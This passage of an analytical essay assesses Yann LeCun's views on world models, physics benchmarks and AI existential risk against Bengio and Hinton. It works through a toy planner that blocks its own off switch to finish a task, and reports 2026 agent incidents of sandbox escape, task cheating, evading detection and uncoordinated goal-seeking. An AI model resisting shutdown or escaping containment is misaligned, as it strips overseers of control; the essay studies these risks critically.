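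Even in that study, V-JEPA was close to chance on collisions and on solid objects passing through each other, and it could process only three or four seconds of video at a time. The researchers also picked the context length that gave the best score for each model and physical property. In *Time-JEPA* (2026), which used one fixed setting throughout, the original V-JEPA scored 50.7% on GRASP.

A harder test followed within months, also from Meta. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, used realistic scenes with moving cameras, shadows and objects that pass out of sight for longer. The gap between JEPA and the LLM almost disappeared:

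| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Representations | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Representations | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed video | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | | | 96.4% |

On a separate set of videos whose answers Meta kept private, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% and Gemini 56.1%. Cosmos, a generative model, scored 85% on the older test, which is also awkward for LeCun because he tells researchers to abandon generative models.

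More video doesn't seem to be the answer. V-JEPA 2 had trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA on video closer to a child's experience, 472 hours from cameras on three children's heads. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 52% for V-JEPA 2, though Su and colleagues point out that 472 hours is far less than a child sees. LeCun's sum implies that children learn physics from the data that reaches their eyes. They may do so in a way that JEPA doesn't yet capture, or they may also need something else, perhaps the experience of moving and touching things.

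Later work casts doubt on whether V-JEPA's prediction error measures surprise about physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform, where it should stop, or a hole, which it should fall through. In both cases, V-JEPA 2's error was higher on average when the ball stopped than when it kept falling. The error depended on how the ball moved, whether or not that motion was physically possible.

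In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) checked whether the error rises at the place and time of the violation. They tested a small V-JEPA on 150 pairs, early in its training on video from babies' head cameras. It got 66 right, but in 19 of those, the error around the violation alone would have given the wrong answer. The two measures agreed much more often by the end of training. LeWorldModel has a similar weakness. On the two-room task in *Two Actions from One State* (2026), its peak surprise when an object teleported was only 1.3 times its surprise when something changed colour. Modifying how a JEPA was trained raised the ratio to 7.5, so this weakness may be fixable.

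A model's representations could contain physical knowledge that its prediction error doesn't reveal, but results from probing them are mixed. On IntPhys 2, Hristov and colleagues distinguished possible from impossible events with 58% accuracy using V-JEPA 2's representations and 49% using those of a pixel-predicting model. With a more flexible probe, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reported 78% for V-JEPA 2 and 76% for VideoMAE, which predicts pixels. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that video generators did about as well as encoders such as V-JEPA 2, with all of them scoring between 55% and 68%. These results give some support to LeCun's claim that predicting representations is the key to learning physics, but they don't show a consistent advantage over the alternatives.

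The IntPhys 2 scores date from 2025, but newer multimodal models still do badly on related tests. *TriPhysBench* (2026) sets physics problems based on video, and the best of the six models tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 0.50. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests perception rather than physics, using puzzles that require looking back and forth across an image, such as counting connected shapes. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. This is strong evidence for Moravec's paradox, since Fable 5 is among the best models at reasoning and coding.

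### Household robots and driverless cars

Household robots have made some progress with the kind of model LeCun dismisses. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot controlled by a system built on a vision-language model tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It often made mistakes. When 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot that October, it planned to have human operators take over remotely for chores the robot couldn't do. It is still fair to judge such machines against LeCun's example of a ten-year-old, who can clear a table and fill a dishwasher without practice.

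Driverless cars are much further along. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to a November 2026 Fortune report, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo's cars are not Level 5, though, because they operate only in certain areas, and they needed far more practice than a teenager's 20 hours.

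They also still fail in unusual situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. A learner driver would probably have known to stop behind the police, which is the kind of common sense LeCun says machines lack. Yet Waymo's cars already have fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers do.

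## Would limited language models mean that AI poses no existential risk?

In June 2023, LeCun told Griffiths that autoregressive LLMs were "intrinsically unsafe" and would stay unsafe if scaling took them to human level. He didn't believe scaling would do that, and he said he wasn't worried because he had "a solution", a safer design that nobody had built yet. His reassurance therefore depended on LLMs being limited and on something better replacing them. He needs other arguments for whatever AI comes after LLMs, and Bengio and Hinton have answered most of them.

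### The Munk Debate and the question of time

On 22 June 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in Toronto against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued for it. Mitchell thought superhuman AI was too remote to worry about. According to von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was coming but said people would keep it under control, and compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity.

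Bengio agreed with LeCun about the models available then. He told Griffiths beforehand that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself, and that such models answered without the deliberate thinking he called "System 2". But many researchers were working on that gap, and he thought closing it could take anywhere from a few years to decades. Even 20 years would worry him, because governments had done little about climate change for decades. The first commercial reasoning models came out 15 months later, at the early end of his range, though they don't supply everything he found missing.

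LeCun has suggested that architectures other than LLMs could reach human-level AI within five to ten years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. If he is right, human-level AI will arrive well within Bengio's 20 years, even if LLMs play no part in it. He was more cautious about superintelligence. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* reported that he said "Possibly not in mine" when asked about its arrival at a 2026 summit in India.

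Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% after it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell. But the voting system in the hall broke down and the organisers collected the final votes by email, so the small change may reflect who replied.

Bengio's best point on stage was telling LeCun that proposing solutions to the safety problem meant admitting "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed" (*Munk Debate on AI*). LeCun calls the risk negligible because he expects engineers to deal with it, but that prediction depends on somebody taking the problem seriously enough to do the work.

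### Does a dangerous AI need a wish to dominate?

LeCun argues that evolution gave some social animals an urge to dominate, and that machines won't have it unless somebody builds it in. He seems right that intelligence and ambition are different, but Bengio's argument doesn't require ambition. Bengio told Griffiths that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal, because a system has to survive long enough to achieve it. Controlling its surroundings, including people, helps too.

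The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this argument is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In a Facebook debate with Russell and others in 2019, LeCun replied that only a very stupid designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. This is a better answer than the one about baboons and orangutans, but LeCun concedes by it that the danger could arise without any urge to dominate, and safety then depends on the quality of the safeguards.

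LeCun also told Griffiths that only people with bad intentions have an incentive to build dangerous machines, since customers won't want them. Tegmark, interviewed for the same series, said that companies that replace their workers and managers with AI will beat those that don't, and that armies face the same competitive pressure. In a 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argued that companies pursuing profit can't be relied on to protect everyone else. He also argued that work on laws and treaties should start even if human-level AI is far off, because they take years to put in place.

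### Turbojets

LeCun told Griffiths that asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930, before anyone had built a turbojet, how to make one safe. He expects safety to come from a long and difficult engineering effort, as it did for jets.

The history of jets partly supports LeCun. Two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in flight in 1954. Investigators traced the accidents to metal fatigue, and their findings made later aircraft safer. Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'* objected after the Munk Debate that experts have often been certain their inventions were safe until those inventions killed people. LeCun can accept this, since he has said that mistakes with AI may hurt some people, as mistakes with cars and aeroplanes have, but won't wipe out humanity.

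The jet analogy works only if early failures are small enough to learn from. Unlike a crashed jet, a failed AI system might mislead investigators or copy itself elsewhere. LeCun expects small failures because he thinks progress will be gradual. In Seoul in October 2026, 박 reported, he said that AI advances step by step in many fields, so an AI with superpowers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. Gradual progress would give developers more chances to find faults, but they would still have to notice them and stop for long enough to fix them while their competitors carried on.

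### The exchanges with Bengio and Hinton after the debate

In an October 2023 Facebook post, LeCun called on the "silent majority" of AI scientists who believe in AI's power and reliability to speak up. Bengio replied that nobody yet knows how to design powerful AI that is safe, and he compared releasing such systems openly to handing out dangerous weapons. According to VentureBeat, LeCun answered that researchers should design AI to be safe instead of imagining catastrophes, and that the comparison was wrong because AI is meant to enhance human intelligence. His answer about weapons is weak, since people can do harm with things that have a peaceful purpose. Bengio granted that restricting access would reduce the risk but not remove it.

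LeCun's stronger objection to restricting access was that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models, as he told Hinton on X, according to Business Insider. Bengio partly agrees, since he called concentration of power the "number two" problem after existential risk, but LeCun puts it first. Both dangers are real, and a policy that reduces one may increase the other.

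Hinton, who was not defending a business, cited his departure from Google as evidence against the claim that big technology companies had invented the fear of extinction. LeCun did not accuse those companies' leaders of lying. According to VentureBeat, he thought some were sincerely worried but had a "superiority complex".

Later in 2023, Hinton wrote on X that by putting the risk so low, LeCun was giving a big weight to his own opinion and a tiny weight to those of many equally qualified experts. Suppose one expert puts the risk at one in a million and another, just as competent, puts it at 10%. Someone who trusts them equally and averages their estimates gets about 5%. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers that autumn, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5% or 10%, depending on the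 wording. This counts against LeCun's suggestion that a silent majority of experts agrees with him. The researchers were guessing and could share the same error, but their answers show that LeCun's confidence is unusual in his field.

Hinton also suggested to LeCun that their main disagreement was about whether LLMs understand what they say. Hinton thinks they probably do. LeCun had told TIME that the main difference was about the wish to dominate. These are separate disputes, and resolving the first would settle little about the second. LLMs might understand a great deal and still be obedient, and a later system that does understand might be hard to control even if LLMs understand nothing.

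Hinton and LeCun moved closer on how to control AI in August 2025, when both called for building concern for people into it. At a conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed giving AI something like a mother's care for her baby, because this was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own idea, and that the hard-wired guardrails should include empathy and submission to humans. LeCun has proposed a design for such AI, though Hinton doesn't claim to know how to build it.

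### How objective-driven AI is supposed to be safe

LeCun wants systems that plan their actions "so as to fulfill an objective" and remain controllable, as LeCun (2024) put it in slides for his Harvard lecture. An LLM's training makes acceptable answers more likely. An objective-driven system would instead check each plan against its objectives before acting:

1. The system considers a possible sequence of actions.
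2. Its world model predicts the states that would follow.
3. A task cost measures how far those states fall short of the goal, and guardrail costs penalise any that are unsafe.
4. The system searches for the sequence with the lowest total and begins to carry it out.

For each plan, the calculation is

predicted cost = task cost of the predicted states + guardrail costs of the predicted states

This shows why Bengio and LeCun both have a point about self-preservation. Suppose a robot is delivering boxes and its operator reaches for the off switch. If the robot lets itself be switched off, the boxes don't arrive and the task cost is 5. If it blocks the switch, they arrive and the cost is 0. (All the numbers here are made up.) The planner picks the action with the lower cost, so the robot blocks the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. If its designers add a guardrail cost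 of 10 for blocking the switch, blocking has a total cost of 10 and shutting down still has a cost of 5, so the robot lets the operator switch it off.

The guardrail works here because the world model predicted the blocked switch and the designer had thought of it. The next example shows what happens if the prediction is wrong:

| Plan | Task cost | Harm the model predicts | Predicted total | Real harm | Real total |
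|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The planner picks B. A stricter guardrail wouldn't change this, because a hundred times a predicted harm of zero is still zero.

Searching through more plans can make the problem worse. Suppose one in every thousand possible plans looks better than all the safe ones only because the model fails to predict a harm. A planner that compares 100 plans drawn at random has about a 10% chance of finding one of these. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost 100%. Designers could make the planner avoid situations where its predictions are uncertain, if it can detect that uncertainty. LeCun listed planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems in his 2024 slides.

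Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, criticized the cost module in LeCun's position paper in 2023. Hard-wiring a cost stops training from altering it, but the designers still have to decide what to hard-wire. LeCun suggests drives such as curiosity and a good feeling when people nearby are joyful. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to turn a concern for human welfare into code that keeps its meaning in a very capable system, and that LeCun's approach would produce AI that pursued its own interests with callous disregard for people. An AI with a drive to produce signs of joy, for example, might satisfy it more easily by drugging people than by treating them kindly. The design also includes a critic that learns to estimate future costs and could learn to estimate them incorrectly.

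LeCun gave his general reply to this kind of criticism in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone. LeCun said that a system that optimises its objectives while it runs will behave according to them. The objectives must then be matched to human values, which he said was not as hard as Yudkowsky claimed. The first claim holds only if the system's world model is accurate. LeCun has not shown that matching objectives to human values is easy, and Byrnes's critique focuses on that problem.

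If LeCun succeeds, his system may be closer to what Bengio fears than an LLM that only imitates text. It would predict the consequences of its actions and search for the actions that best achieve its goals. Bengio's argument about self-preservation applies most directly to such a system. But LeCun would write the system's objectives down, so people could at least inspect them. This is an advantage over the LLM-based agents of 2026, because, as Bengio points out in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, training by trial and error gives these agents goals that aren't always explicit.

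Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Bengio was "very confident" that developers could build AI without hidden goals. His proposed alternative, "Scientist AI", would make truthful, probabilistic predictions about the world without acting in it. LeCun also wants a good predictor but would connect it to a planner. Bengio would leave the planner out, which would avoid many of the dangers but also give up much of what companies want to sell.

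### The agent incidents of 2026

LeCun's remarks to Forlini in October 2026 about leaky sandboxes were part of a wider dismissal of the recent incidents with AI agents, including the Hugging Face hack. He had "zero concerns" about them and called them "totally preventable". He said many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and he may well be right. An OpenAI safety researcher had made a similar complaint that week, and gave it as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm.

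But LeCun's argument against alarm relied partly on sandboxes. In 2023 he assured Griffiths that developers would keep early systems, still much less intelligent than people, in a sandbox where the developers could turn them off. Three years later, one of the richest AI companies failed to keep agents that LeCun considers far below human level inside a sandbox. Better engineering might have prevented this, but his argument requires companies to do that engineering well and to keep doing it as the agents improve.

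His claim that the agents did exactly what people asked of them is harder to accept. Bengio's September 2026 account of the year's incidents describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. The people who set a task may have asked for a high score, but not for a cyberattack. If LeCun means that the agents pursued the literal goal in ways their makers didn't intend, he is describing what safety researchers call misalignment.

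Bengio tentatively attributes such misbehaviour to how models are trained. Models first learn to imitate text by people who had goals, including staying alive and gaining control. They are then trained by trial and error, which rewards them for completing tasks and pleasing human raters, whom they can deceive. Larger models with more training are better at finding ways to succeed, so he expects the misbehaviour to get more severe unless developers change how they train their models. A better sandbox might contain such agents, but it wouldn't change what their training had rewarded.

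None of these incidents came close to threatening humanity's existence, but they are evidence that AI systems can become hard to control before they reach human level in every respect.

### Can AI do great harm without being human-level?

A virus has no intelligence and can kill millions of people. An AI that can't clear a table could still help someone make a deadly virus or attack a power grid, if it is good enough at biology or hacking. Bengio told Griffiths that the main danger was people with malicious or misguided intentions instructing powerful AI. Mitchell, on LeCun's side of the debate, called misuse the only plausible route to disaster, but thought society was too resilient for such a disaster to be existential.

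LeCun accepts that misuse is a danger, as it has been with every technology. But he argues that good people outnumber bad ones and are better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. His example is social media companies, which use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

The example works for harms that defenders can miss some of the time without catastrophe. A filter that catches 99 of every 100 terrorist videos does a lot of good, but the same success rate against engineered pandemics would still let one in every 100 through, and better AI can't instantly manufacture and deliver a vaccine. Byrnes adds that good people will have powerful AI on their side only if somebody has worked out how to make it do what they want.

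The open models LeCun supports also make it harder for defenders to keep their lead, because attackers can download the same systems. Hinton mocked the case for open models on X in 2023 by proposing to open-source nuclear weapons too, since the good guys would always have bigger ones. The comparison is unfair to the extent that AI, unlike a bomb, can help with defence. Open models let thousands of outside researchers find and fix weaknesses, and defenders usually have more computing power. Whether these advantages are enough depends on the kind of attack. Software companies can often patch a flaw within days, but immunising people against a new disease takes longer.

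LeCun's claim that weak systems can't threaten humanity's existence is more plausible than a claim that they can't cause a catastrophe, because even a terrible pandemic or cyberattack would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. The limits he finds in LLMs, such as poor physical common sense, make it harder for them to take over the world by themselves, but offer much less protection when a person who wants to cause harm uses an LLM for help and does the physical work.
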